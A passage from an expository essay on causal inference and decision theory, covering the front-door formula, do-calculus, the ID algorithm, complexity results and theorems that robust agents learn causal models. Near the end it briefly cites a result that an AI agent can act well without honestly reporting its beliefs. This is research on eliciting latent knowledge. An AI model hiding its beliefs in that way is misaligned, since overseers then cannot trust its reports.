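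The closest real counterpart to Shpitser's HAART problem is a study of zidovudine, an early HIV drug. In *Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine*, Hernán, Brumback and Robins (2000) followed 2,178 HIV-positive men in four American metropolitan areas. During the study, 1,296 started the drug and 750 died. CD4 count, a measure of the immune cells that HIV destroys, predicted both death and starting zidovudine, and past use of the drug predicted later CD4 counts. Hernán and colleagues calculated the ratio of users' death rate to non-users' in several ways.

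| Analysis | Mortality rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 3.6 | 3.0 to 4.3 |
| Adjusted for health at the start of the study | 2.3 | 1.9 to 2.8 |
| Adjusted for current health as well, by ordinary regression | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Weighted for changing health | 0.7 | 0.6 to 1.0 |

The unadjusted ratio suggests that zidovudine more than triples mortality, and the drug still looks harmful after adjusting for health at the start. Adding current health to an ordinary regression lowers the ratio to 0.4, which makes the drug look highly protective. Hernán and colleagues warn that this figure has no causal interpretation, because earlier treatment had already affected the measures of current health. They add that these measures and death will nearly always share some unmeasured cause, such as the number of stem cells in a man's bone marrow. Comparing men with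 equal current health then creates a spurious link between past treatment and survival, as frailty did in the invented table.

Their preferred figure of 0.7 comes from weighting each observation by the inverse of the probability that a man with that medical history would have had the treatment he actually had. The HAART table illustrates the method. Among early starters with poor vitals, 90% went on to the second stage, so those 180 count as 180 / 0.9 = 200 patients, and their 99 deaths count as 110. Among early starters with good vitals, only 10% went on, so those 80 count as 800 patients, and their 12 deaths count as 120. The total is 230 deaths among 1,000 patients, or 0.23, the same as the g-formula gave. The two methods coincide exactly when the variables take only a few values, the researchers measure them at only a few times, and the study is large.

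Real data rarely meet those conditions. After two years of follow-up, one man's treatment history had an estimated probability of only 0.002, so he would have counted 500 times. The researchers stabilised the weights by multiplying them by a second probability, after which the weights at that point ranged from 0.14 to 6.67. Without this step, they got almost the same ratio, 0.76, but the confidence interval just included no effect. More fundamentally, the method assumes that the records contain every variable that influenced both treatment and survival. Hernán and colleagues say nobody can check this from the data and it is never exactly true in practice. The study gives fairly strong reason to distrust the 3.6 and somewhat weaker reason to believe the 0.7.

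### Decision trees need the same inputs

Shpitser described his examples as concrete problems in medical decision making. Health economists' standard tool for such problems is the decision tree, which branches first on the treatment and then on each thing that may happen to the patient. Korf, Hunink and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-analytical models as causal models*, argue that the probabilities on its branches must be causal. Their example has a treatment A and two later health outcomes, B and C, that determine costs and quality of life. To compare treatments, the analyst needs the probability of each combination of B and C if everyone received a given treatment. She splits this into the probability of B under that treatment and the probability of C under that treatment given B.

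The solution to the HAART problem is a tree of this kind, with P(c | a0) on the branches for vitals and P(y | a0, c, a1) on the branches for death. Drawing the tree does not determine these probabilities. Korf and colleagues point out that the same tree can fit both a graph in which B influences C and one in which it does not, and they recommend publishing the causal graph alongside the tree.

In practice the numbers usually come from several studies, which introduces two sorts of error. *Model bias* comes from the structure of the tree. For example, an analyst might combine a study of outcomes V1 and V2 with another of V1 and V3, even though V2 and V3 are still correlated among patients with the same treatment and V1. *Target bias* comes from the inputs, such as a study that did not randomise the treatment or drew on a different population. This analysis supports Shpitser's narrower point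 that raw conditional probabilities are the wrong inputs for choosing a treatment, though it is not intended as a criticism of EDT.

### A hidden confounder and a recorded mediator

So far the g-formula alone would have been enough. Applied to a different graph each time, it gives the formulas for the randomised trial, the recorded confounder and the HAART case, where the hidden cause doesn't appear in the final formula. But in Shpitser's fourth problem, the hidden variable influences the treatment itself.

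Suppose that some people eat faeces, and that this protects against stomach cancer solely by supplying certain gut bacteria. People who do it of their own accord are not a random sample, and may already have been at higher risk of cancer. Let A be the practice, W the presence of the bacteria, Y stomach cancer, and U whatever hidden trait influences both A and Y. The graph is A → W → Y, with U → A and U → Y. A doctor must decide whether to recommend the treatment to a new patient at risk.

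Suppose half the population has the trait. Of those who have it, 90% follow the practice, compared with 10% of the rest. The bacteria are present in 80% of the people who follow the practice and in 20% of the others. For people with the trait, the risk of cancer is 60% with the bacteria and 80% without. For people without the trait, it is 10% with the bacteria and 30% without. The bacteria lower everyone's risk by 20 percentage points. Researchers who could not see the trait would record the following data for 1,000 people.

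| Practice | Bacteria | People | Cancers | Cancer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Present | 400 | 220 | 55% |
| Yes | Absent | 100 | 75 | 75% |
| No | Present | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| No | Absent | 400 | 140 | 35% |

The raw cancer rates are 295 / 500 = 0.59 for those who follow the practice and 155 / 500 = 0.31 for those who do not. To find the true effect, we can use the hidden trait for a moment. Someone drawn at random has an even chance of having it, so her risk is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35 with the bacteria and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55 without them. Therefore

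P(cancer | do(A = 1)) = 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.39

P(cancer | do(A = 0)) = 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.51

The treatment lowers the risk by 12 points, while the raw rates make it appear to raise the risk by 28.

None of the earlier formulas gives this answer from the recorded data. Averaging over W as if it were a confounder gives 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.65 with the practice and 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.25 without, which is further from the truth than the raw rates. The formula from the HAART problem weights by P(w | a) instead, which with only one treatment decision reproduces the raw rates of 0.59 and 0.31. The doctor cannot average over U because no one recorded it.

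Shpitser's solution estimates the two links of the chain separately and then joins them. U does not influence W, so nothing confounds the first link, and the record shows directly that the practice raises the share of people with the bacteria from 20% to 80%. The second link, from the bacteria to cancer, is confounded. People with the bacteria mostly follow the practice, and people who follow the practice mostly have the trait. But this connection runs through A, which is on record. Among people who are alike in A, the bacteria are unrelated to the trait, so their effect can be found by averaging over A just as the second problem averaged over vitals:

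P(cancer | do(W = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.35

P(cancer | do(W = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.55

These are the figures that we got by using the trait, but now they come entirely from the record. Since the practice affects cancer only through the bacteria, weighting them by 0.8 and 0.2, and then by 0.2 and 0.8, gives 0.39 and 0.51 again. In one line, this is the front-door formula:

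P(y | do(a)) = Σ P(w | a) · Σ P(y | w, a′) · P(a′),

where the outer sum runs over w and the inner sum over a′.

The treatment variable has two roles in the formula. In P(w | a), it is the act whose effect we want to know. In the inner sum, a′ ranges over what people in the record did, regardless of which act the doctor is now considering, and serves as evidence about the hidden trait U. There, P(y | w, a′) equals Σ P(u | a′) · P(y | w, u). Averaging this over a′ turns P(u | a′) into P(u), which is why the formula can correct for a trait that nobody has measured.

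### When the front-door formula can be trusted

Pearl published the formula in 1995, and *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) sets out his three conditions. The mediator, W, must lie on every causal route from the act to the outcome. No common cause may leave the act and W correlated. The act must block every non-causal route between W and the outcome. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) gives broader ones under which the formula is still correct.

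Pearl illustrated the formula with smoking. Suppose, as tobacco companies once argued, that a hidden genetic disposition influences both smoking and lung cancer. Suppose also that smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs, and that researchers can measure the tar. The formula would then give the effect of smoking on cancer despite the gene. Breum, Rytgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional*, report two objections to the example. Smoking may cause cancer in ways that do not involve tar, and whatever influences both smoking and cancer may also influence tar deposits.

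Such failures can reverse the recommendation. Suppose the practice in Shpitser's problem also raised everyone's risk of cancer by 15 points through some route other than the bacteria. On balance, it would then raise the risk from 51% to 54%. But the front-door formula would still show a benefit of 12 points, because the inner sum averages the extra harm over everyone in the record and adds it equally to both options.

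Such worries have kept the method rare, although Breum and colleagues list a few applications. In one, researchers evaluated mobile stroke units, using the time from dispatch to clot-dissolving treatment as the mediator. They could not use ordinary adjustment because nobody had measured how staff decided whether to wait for a unit. Another study traces the effect of chronic pain on mortality through opioid prescriptions. In economics, researchers have studied the effect of signing up for job training on employment, with actual enrolment as the mediator.

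Breum and colleagues also cite work showing that the front-door conditions are testable under mild further assumptions, though not from the three recorded variables alone. Like the hospital table, the cancer record above fits more than one graph. In one alternative, the order of events is the same, but there is no hidden trait, and the practice causes cancer both directly and through the bacteria. On that graph the raw rates are correct, and the doctor should advise against the treatment.

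## The general procedure for computing effects, and what it costs

The treatment problems of the previous section needed a new formula whenever the graph changed in an important way. A defender of EDT could not complete the collection by adding a few more formulas, because larger graphs keep requiring new ones. In *What Should We Measure Next?*, Väänänen, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied when recording one more variable makes an unidentifiable effect identifiable. There are exactly two ways to succeed if the original graph has two variables (averaging over a recorded confounder or using the front-door formula), and four if it has three. Covering every graph requires a procedure that takes the graph as input and works out the formula.

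### Two-headed arrows and districts

A usable formula cannot contain hidden variables, so the procedure starts by redrawing the graph without them. It keeps the recorded variables and the arrows between them. If a chain of arrows leads from one recorded variable to another through hidden ones only, a single arrow replaces it. If a hidden variable influences two recorded variables, directly or through other hidden ones, a two-headed arrow joins them. The front-door graph becomes A → W → Y with A ↔ Y. In the HAART graph, C ↔ Y replaces the patients' frailty.

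Shpitser explains that if two graphs look the same after this redrawing, the same effects are identifiable in both. A doctor therefore has to know which pairs of recorded variables might share a hidden cause, but not how many hidden causes there are or what they are.

A district is a set of recorded variables that two-headed arrows link together, directly or in a chain. A variable with no two-headed arrows forms a district by itself. The front-door graph has the districts {A, Y} and {W}, and the HAART graph has {A0}, {C, Y} and {A1}.

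Districts are useful because the joint distribution splits into one factor for each, and every factor describes an intervention. In the front-door graph,

P(a, w, y) = P(w | do(a)) · P(a, y | do(w)).

We can calculate both factors, P(w | a) and P(a) · P(y | a, w), from the record. So we can answer some questions about interventions using records of people on whom nobody intervened. Jin Tian and Pearl published this factorisation in 2002, and *On the trajectories of the ID algorithm* (Lodato, Hiranandani and Iyer, 2026) calls it the decisive step towards a general algorithm.

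### The three rules of do-calculus

Pearl had already proposed the do-calculus in 1995. Its rules rewrite an expression containing do until, if possible, no do is left. Whether a rule applies depends on the paths between variables in the graph. A set of variables blocks a path if it contains the middle variable of a chain (i → m → j) or of a fork (i ← m → j) on that path. It also blocks the path if two arrowheads meet at some variable m on it (i → m ← j) and the set contains neither m nor anything downstream of m. A two-headed arrow counts as a fork whose middle variable is hidden. A set separates two variables if it blocks every path between them.

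In the rules below, x stands for acts already in the expression, c for other observations, and z for the variable the rule is about.

- Rule 1 drops an observation: P(y | do(x), z, c) = P(y | do(x), c). It applies if X and C separate Y from Z once we delete the arrows into X.
- Rule 2 exchanges an act for an observation: P(y | do(x), do(z), c) = P(y | do(x), z, c). It applies if X and C separate Y from Z once we delete the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z.
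- Rule 3 drops an act: P(y | do(x), do(z), c) = P(y | do(x), c). It applies if X and C separate Y from Z once we delete the arrows into X and the arrows into Z. (If Z is still upstream of C after the first deletion, the arrows into Z stay in place.)

In the earlier chain from heater to room temperature to thermometer, rule 1 lets us ignore the heater once we know the temperature. In the front-door graph, rule 2 turns P(w | do(a)) into P(w | a) because, with the arrow out of A deleted, the only path from A to W is A ↔ Y ← W, which is blocked where two arrowheads meet at Y. Rule 3 turns P(y | do(a), do(w)) into P(y | do(w)) because A influences Y only through W, and W is already set.

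*Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (Huang and Valtorta, 2012) shows that rule 1 is redundant. Whenever it applies, one can use rule 2 to turn the observation into an act and then rule 3 to drop the act.

The rules justify each step but do not determine which step to take next, so a researcher who has failed to remove the last do-operator from an expression cannot tell whether the effect is unidentifiable or she has missed a step.

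### How the ID algorithm works

The ID algorithm removes the guesswork. In its modern form, it finds P(y | do(a)) as follows.

1. Keep the outcome, and every variable from which a chain of arrows leads to the outcome without passing through an act. Set the others aside, including the acts.
2. Split the variables kept into districts, using only the two-headed arrows among them.
3. For each district D, find the probability of its values when an intervention sets its parents, meaning the variables outside D with arrows into D.
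4. Multiply these probabilities, and sum over all the variables kept except the outcome.

As a formula,

P(y | do(a)) = Σ ∏ P(d | do(parents of D)),

where the product runs over the districts.

The third step is the difficult one. For each district, the algorithm returns to the full graph and the joint distribution and tries to fix every variable outside the district, one at a time. Fixing a variable R turns the current distribution into the one that would result from setting R. This deletes every arrowhead into R from the graph and divides the distribution by the probability of R given the variables that are not downstream of it. If nothing is downstream of R, the division amounts to summing R out.

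The algorithm may fix R only if no variable is both downstream of R and in the same district as R. Each such step repeats the reasoning of the problem with a recorded confounder. Here R is the treatment, the variables downstream of it are the outcomes, and the rest are the contents of the patient's file. If R shared a hidden cause with a downstream variable, the file would be missing a confounder. A chain of two-headed arrows between R and a downstream variable would also confound the comparison, because comparing people who are alike in the variables along the chain creates a correlation between its ends.

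In the HAART problem, the acts are A0 and A1, so the algorithm keeps C and Y, which form one district. Neither act has a two-headed arrow, so the algorithm can fix both. It divides the joint distribution by P(a0) and P(a1 | a0, c), then sums over C to get the formula from the previous section. If the doctors had reacted to signs of frailty that were not in the file, there would be a two-headed arrow A1 ↔ Y, and the algorithm could not fix A1.

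In the front-door graph, the algorithm keeps W and Y. No two-headed arrow joins them, so each is a district, and

P(y | do(a)) = Σ P(w | do(a)) · P(y | do(w)).

To find P(w | do(a)), the algorithm has to fix A and Y. It cannot fix A first, because Y is downstream of A and in the same district. Nothing is downstream of Y, so it can sum Y out, which leaves P(a, w) and removes the two-headed arrow. It can then fix A by dividing by P(a), which gives P(w | a).

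To find P(y | do(w)), the algorithm has to fix both A and W, and again it can't fix A first. It starts with W, which has no two-headed arrow. Dividing the joint distribution by P(w | a) leaves P(a) · P(y | a, w) and removes the arrow A → W. Nothing is now downstream of A, so the algorithm sums it out, which gives Σ P(a′) · P(y | w, a′). Combining the two results gives the front-door formula.

Without the mediator, the graph is A → Y with A ↔ Y. The algorithm keeps only Y, which leaves A as the one variable to fix. A can't be fixed because Y is both downstream of A and in A's district, and there is no other variable to fix first, so the algorithm reports failure.

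No other method would succeed here either, because the earlier example of a drug and a hidden trait has this graph, and its records fit both a drug that does nothing and one that would raise the death rate to 75% if everyone took it.

### What the completeness proofs promise

Pearl conjectured that the three rules of his do-calculus were enough to derive every identifiable effect. Two teams proved this independently in 2006, in conference papers that went online in 2012. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) summarises the proof that the ID algorithm is complete. Whenever the algorithm fails, Shpitser and Pearl construct two models in which every variable is 0 or 1 and the hidden variables are fair coins. The models give the same distribution of observations but different effects. Since one can rewrite each step of the algorithm as a series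 of do-calculus steps, the calculus is complete too. Huang and Valtorta reached the same conclusion with their own algorithm.

Shpitser and Pearl also extended the result to effects conditional on an observation, which matter for an agent who does not choose all her acts in advance. A doctor might order a test, see the result z, and then give the treatment x_z that his policy prescribes for that result. The probability of the outcome y under this policy is

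Σ P(z | do(x_z)) · P(y | do(x_z), z).

The procedure uses rule 2 to turn as many observations as possible into acts, and reduces the rest to a problem that the ID algorithm can handle. An observation can make an effect identifiable. Suppose a drug acts on survival only through a blood marker, and a hidden cause influences both who takes the drug and the marker. The drug's overall effect on survival is not identifiable. But among patients with a known marker level, survival does not depend on the drug, so P(y | do(x), z) equals P(y | z). In other graphs, an observation makes an identifiable effect unidentifiable.

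All these results assume that the graph is correct and the joint distribution is known exactly, so an estimate from a few hundred patients may still be poor. Huang and Valtorta also require every combination of recorded values to have a positive probability, so that no conditional probability is undefined. The proofs use only what the graph implies, so an analyst who assumes more, for instance that all effects are linear, can sometimes compute effects on which the ID algorithm fails.

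A further limit is that the do-calculus is incomplete when the data may be any collection of partial records. *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash, November 2026) shows this using a new definition of completeness that does not depend on an algorithm. The paper points out that earlier researchers had never formally defined completeness for the do-calculus. They had shown in each case that a particular algorithm was complete and used only the three rules. The 2006 result still holds under the new definition, as do later extensions to certain collections of experiments.

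Their counterexample has the graph W ← X ↔ Z → T. One study recorded X and Z together, another X and T, and a third Z and W. No study recorded W and T together, but the three studies determine how they vary together. Suppose each variable is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the correlations are 0.2 between X and Z, 0.1 between X and T, and 0.1 between Z and W. The correlation between W and T must then be 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.05. If X and Z are uncorrelated, this formula divides by zero, although the correct answer is then 0. The do-calculus and the ordinary rules of probability can produce only formulas built by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, and Kivva and colleagues prove that no single formula of this kind is right in every case. Computing the answer in every case requires solving a system of linear equations.

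Medical evidence often comes from a collection of separate studies, and nobody yet has a complete procedure for computing effects from arbitrary collections. If "causal inference-complete" means able to use any data, no existing method meets the standard. The ID algorithm is complete for the problems that Shpitser posed, in which the agent has one graph and one joint distribution.

### Hedges, and a correction from 2023

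Whenever the ID algorithm fails, the graph contains a pattern that Shpitser and Pearl named a hedge. It consists of two sets of recorded variables, one inside the other. Two-headed arrows link the members of each set. The larger set contains at least one of the acts and the smaller set contains none. In both sets, arrows lead from every member to the same final variables, called the roots. Arrows also lead from the roots to the outcome without passing through an act. When the graph is A → Y with A ↔ Y, the hedge is {Y} inside {A, Y}. The hidden causes link the act so closely to the variables it influences that no sequence of fixing steps can separate them.

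The 2006 work included a criterion based on this pattern, but Shpitser showed in 2023 that part of it is wrong. He credited the statistician Ema Perkovic with bringing a counterexample to his attention. The criterion was that an effect is identifiable if and only if the graph contains no hedge for it and no hedge for the effect of any single act on any single outcome. The second condition is the incorrect one. It seems natural because someone who can predict the result of two acts together should presumably be able to predict the result of one.

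In the counterexample, the two acts are a first treatment A1 and a second treatment A2. Doctors choose A1 based on a patient's test result W. A1 affects both A2 and survival Y, and A2 also affects Y. One hidden cause affects both W and A2, and another affects both W and Y. The arrows are therefore W → A1, A1 → A2, A1 → Y, A2 → Y, W ↔ A2 and W ↔ Y.

To find the effect of setting both treatments, the algorithm keeps only Y, since W influences Y only through the acts. It cannot start by fixing A2, which is in the same district as Y by way of W. But it can fix A1. This deletes W → A1, so nothing is downstream of W any more, and the algorithm can sum W out. The two-headed arrows disappear with it, and A2 becomes fixable. The result is

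P(y | do(a1), do(a2)) = Σ P(w) · P(y, a2 | a1, w) / Σ P(w) · P(a2 | a1, w),

where both sums run over w.

Suppose the doctor sets only A2 and lets his colleagues choose A1 as usual. W again influences survival through A1, so the algorithm has to keep it. Because W also links A2 to Y, A2 can never be fixed. The hedge is {W, Y} inside {W, Y, A2}. The doctor can compare all the plans that specify both treatments, but he cannot predict what happens if he specifies only the second. Under the old criterion, neither effect would have been identifiable.

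The mistake did not affect the algorithm or the proof that it is complete. In the corrected criterion, an effect is unidentifiable if and only if there is a hedge for that very effect. Shpitser gives two equivalent conditions in terms of fixing, and both mean that, for some district, the algorithm cannot fix all the variables outside it.

### The cost of finding the formula

The algorithm doesn't have to search through the possible orders for fixing the variables, which number more than two quintillion for 20 variables. Fixing only deletes arrows, and Shpitser observes that deleting an arrow never makes a fixable variable unfixable. The algorithm can therefore fix any variable that is currently fixable and never has to backtrack. If none of the remaining variables is fixable, no other order would have worked.

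The original version of the algorithm has seven lines and calls itself on smaller problems. For an identifiable effect in a graph with n recorded variables, Lodato and colleagues prove that it makes at most 3 + k(n + 1) calls, where k is the number of districts into which it splits the problem and is always less than n. In the front-door graph, n is 3 and k is 2, so the limit is 11, and the algorithm makes 6 calls. With 20 variables, the limit is at most 402. Each call involves only simple operations on the graph. Testing whether an effect is identifiable requires only the graph, not the data. Väänänen and colleagues use a version that does just this test, and their bound is roughly n²(n + m) steps per test, where m is the number of arrows.

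Deciding identifiability therefore takes polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the graph's size. It cannot be NP-complete unless every problem in NP can also be solved in polynomial time, which hardly anyone believes. So computer scientists' strict sense of "complete" does not fit the problem Shpitser had in mind.

The formulas can still become unwieldy. Lodato and colleagues give an example with six acts and one outcome in which the answer is a single sum over a product of four conditional probabilities. When they add two arrows to the graph, the algorithm's answer has three nested sums and ratios that contain other ratios. Each further pair of acts connected in the same way adds another level of nesting. Some nested formulas can be simplified after the algorithm produces them.

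These results bear on the third premise of Shpitser's argument, that no finite list of patches covers all graphs. If each patch is a fixed formula, the premise is clearly true, because even adding a third stage to the HAART problem requires a formula with another factor. A general recipe such as the g-formula handles any number of stages, but it requires a record of every relevant variable. With hidden causes, the structure of the answer changes from graph to graph, as the nested formulas show. A defender of EDT therefore needs something like the ID algorithm. This addition can be small, because the algorithm's seven lines generate all these formulas.

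Writing a formula down is also much easier than evaluating it. A sum over 20 confounders with two values each has more than a million terms. *The Hardness of Reasoning about Probabilities and Causality* (van der Zander, Bläser and Liśkiewicz, 2023) points out that the ID algorithm runs in polynomial time only because it can use the summation sign. Writing out every term would take exponential time.

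### Reasoning from causal claims in general

The ID algorithm solves one kind of problem, given one graph and one complete record. An agent might instead have a list of causal and statistical beliefs, for example that a drug would save at least 60% of patients, that at most 10% would die because of it, and that half of those who take it now survive. She might ask whether any causal model makes all of them true, which computer scientists call the satisfiability problem. Solving it also lets her check whether a conclusion follows from some premises, because it does exactly when no model makes the premises true and the conclusion false.

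To prove that causal reasoning is no harder than probabilistic reasoning, Mossé and colleagues translated causal statements into statistical ones. Their translation relies on complete descriptions of what value each variable would take under each possible intervention. With one drug and one outcome, for example, there are four types of patient: those who would survive either way, only with the drug, only without it, or not at all. The probability of survival if everyone takes the drug is then the share of patients who belong to the first two types.

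Their formal languages had no summation sign, so a sum over many variables had to be written out term by term. Computer scientists measure difficulty relative to the length of the question, so writing out the sum makes a problem look easier than it is. Van der Zander and colleagues added the summation sign for probabilities and interventions. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (Dörfler, van der Zander and colleagues, 2024) completed the classification. The satisfiability problem in each cell of the table is complete for the class named there.

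| Operations allowed on probabilities | Ordinary probabilities | Interventions | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | NP | NP | NP |
| Addition and multiplication | ∃ℝ | ∃ℝ | ∃ℝ |
| Addition and the summation sign | NP^PP | PSPACE | NEXP |
| Addition, multiplication and the summation sign | succ-∃ℝ | succ-∃ℝ | succ-∃ℝ |

NP contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check, and NP^PP those whose solutions are quick to check with the help of a device that can count. PSPACE problems can be solved with a moderate amount of memory, but may take a very long time. For problems in NEXP, even checking a solution may take exponential time. The class ∃ℝ covers whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, and succ-∃ℝ covers the same question for systems so large that they can only be described in compressed form.

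In the third row, difficulty increases from probabilities to interventions to counterfactuals, provided that the three complexity classes really differ, as most computer scientists believe. This qualifies the conclusion that causal reasoning is no harder than probabilistic reasoning. An agent who used only ordinary probabilities would face an easier problem in that row, but she would be unable to express much of what she needs. To state that two variables are independent, she has to multiply their probabilities, and independence is most of what a causal graph implies about the data. Once her language includes multiplication, all three kinds of reasoning are equally hard.

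These results concern the worst case. Ganian, Gründel and Wietheger (2025), in *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, found the first manageable cases. When the statements use only addition and involve few variables, each with few possible values, the time needed grows polynomially with the length of the list, even if the list includes counterfactuals. If the statements involve only ordinary probabilities, there can be many variables, as long as the pattern of which variables occur together in a statement is close to a tree. The paper also shows that this second method does not extend to interventions, and that neither method works when statements use multiplication, under standard assumptions about complexity.

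## Whether choosing well requires knowing the effects

In the fourth step of his argument, Shpitser infers that a rule that picks the right act on every causal graph must contain a general procedure for working out effects, such as the ID algorithm. But a doctor with two options only needs to know which death rate is lower. If some rule got every such comparison right without determining any of the rates, the step would fail.

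### Reading an effect off a series of choices

No rule can do this if it must also choose correctly when other options are available. In the hospital where C is a prior illness, the risk of death under treatment is 0.36. Suppose the doctor can either treat his patients himself or send them to a clinic where the risk of death is known to be t. He should treat them himself if t is above 0.36 and send them to the clinic if t is below it. An observer who does not know the risk under treatment can therefore find it by varying t and watching where a doctor who always chooses correctly switches from one option to the other.

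| Risk at the clinic (t) | Right choice | Range left for the risk under treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Treat | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | Clinic | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | Treat | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | Clinic | 0.3125 to 0.375 |
| 0.34375 | Clinic | 0.34375 to 0.375 |
| 0.359375 | Clinic | 0.359375 to 0.375 |

Each choice halves the range in which the risk could lie. Six choices narrow the range to between about 0.359 and 0.375, and ten would make it less than a tenth of a percentage point wide. The doctor's choices for all values of t determine the risk exactly, because the risk is the value of t at which he switches.

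The same method finds any other effect. To learn P(y | do(a)), suppose the agent wins a prize if and only if y happens, and let her choose between the act a and a lottery that gives her the prize with probability t. Since y can be any combination of values, her choices determine the whole distribution under the intervention.

This construction illustrates Shpitser's claim but is not his own. It translates questions about effects into decisions, as his word "entails" requires. The translation takes little computation, since each further choice adds one binary digit to the answer. A few extra lines would turn a program for choosing correctly into one for computing effects.

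The construction requires the rule to handle the added options, so the argument would not apply to a rule that was reliable only for a fixed list of treatments. Shpitser spoke of arbitrarily complicated graphs, which include these cases because the clinic is one more possible value of the act.

Unlike the ID algorithm's output, the doctor's choices also do not show when the graph and the data fail to determine the risk under treatment. In that case the doctor will still switch at some value of t, and an observer cannot distinguish this switch from one that marks an identifiable effect.

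### Agents that adapt to change

The clinic construction depends on someone offering the agent new options. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved a related result in which the agent's options and utilities stay the same and only her environment changes. They asked whether AI systems must learn causal models to cope with unfamiliar conditions, and concluded that any agent who chooses well under a sufficiently wide range of changes must have learned a causal model of her environment.

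They describe the environment by a causal graph with one decision and one utility. The other variables have finitely many values and include all common causes, but the agent may observe only some of them. She knows what change has occurred, and has to choose well without any trial and error afterwards. The theorem makes two main assumptions:

- The act influences utility only directly, not through other variables in the environment. Classifying an image is an example, since the label does not alter the image.
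- No single policy is best for every possible distribution of the environment. Otherwise the agent could always follow that policy and would have no need to know anything.

Richens and Everitt call these changes local interventions. Each one replaces a variable's value with a function of that value alone, for example by setting it to a constant, raising it by a fixed amount, or swapping yes and no. One can describe such a change without knowing the graph. The theorem also covers mixtures, in which chance decides which of several interventions takes place, and changes that hide some of the agent's usual information.

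For almost all environments, the best policies under all these changes determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all variables upstream of the utility, including those the agent never observes. The exceptions have measure zero, as in the causal hierarchy theorem. They include environments in which one variable affects only the spread of a second variable, while expected utility depends only on the second variable's average.

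A simplified version of one of their medical examples, with invented figures, shows how to infer the model from the choices. A doctor decides whether to give a ward of patients a painkiller. Nobody can test for diseases X and Y. The painkiller is worth 6 to a patient with Y, whom it helps, and −4 to a patient without Y, who gets only the side effects. Withholding it is worth 0. An observer knows these utilities and wants to know how common Y would be if X were cured.

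Suppose that other doctors have cured X in a share q of the patients and Y in the rest, and that nobody knows which patient had which cure. The doctor should give the painkiller if q is large enough. If he switches at q = 0.8, the two options must be equally good there. Writing v for the painkiller's expected value to a patient cured of X, the observer gets

0.8 × v + 0.2 × (−4) = 0,

so v = 1. If p is the share of these patients who have Y, then 6p − 4(1 − p) = 1, which gives p = 0.5. Therefore P(Y | do(no X)) = 0.5.

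The observer imagines the same mixture, except that the first group is given X instead of being cured of it. If the doctor now switches at q = 0.5, the same calculation gives v = 4 and P(Y | do(X)) = 0.8. This differs from the 0.5 found when X was cured, so X influences Y. Finally, suppose the first group is left alone and the doctor switches at q = 2/3. Then 60% of ordinary patients have Y, so a third of them have X. The observer now has the arrow X → Y and all the probabilities, although neither he nor the doctor has observed a disease.

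The general proof repeats this step, starting with the variables that directly influence utility and working back through their causes. At each stage, it mixes the change of interest with an intervention that fixes every variable, under which a different act is best. At the switching point,

q × Δ + (1 − q) × Δ′ = 0,

where Δ is the unknown difference in expected utility between the two acts under the change of interest, and Δ′ is the known difference under the other intervention.

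Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also consider an agent whose regret, the shortfall in expected utility compared with the best policy, is bounded. She may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the recovered probabilities inexact. When the bound is small, the errors grow in proportion to it. The recovered graph contains no false arrows but may lack some weak ones. Conversely, they show that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can choose with low regret under any of these changes, for any utility that depends on the variables in the model.

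A simulation tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden binary variables and an arrow between them. The simulated agent chose at random whenever both acts satisfied the regret bound. Even when the bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two acts before any change, the method recovered the arrow's direction in about 90% of the environments, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The simulation calculated the agent's policies from the true model, so it tests how well an observer can infer a model from imperfect choices, not whether agents trained in practice have such models.

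The theorem comes close to formalizing Shpitser's phrase. Richens and Everitt call a set of questions about interventions "L2-complete" if their answers determine the answers to all questions about interventions (L2 is the second layer of the causal hierarchy). They show that asking which policy is best under each change gives such a set.

Saying that the agent has "learned a causal model" here means only that anyone could use her policies to answer the same causal questions as the model. The theorem does not imply that she draws graphs or thinks about interventions, and she might not be able to state the effects if someone asked. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can choose well without honestly reporting its beliefs. It defines an AI agent as a map from changes to policies, as Richens and Everitt do, and proves that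 no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an agent that reports its beliefs honestly. If Shpitser meant that a successful user of EDT would have to reason explicitly in causal terms, neither the theorem nor the clinic construction establishes this.

The theorem also does not explain how an agent could become so reliable. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that her training data do not identify, so she cannot adapt to every change either. A doctor who has only the records of the two-graph hospital is in this position.

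### When the act changes the environment

Most medical decisions violate the assumption that acts influence utility only directly. A drug saves a patient by changing her health, and the treatment problems in Shpitser's challenge all have this form. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extended the method to acts that change the environment. In one example, an automatic sprinkler waters the grass, and the utility depends on whether the grass is wet and whether the sprinkler was used.

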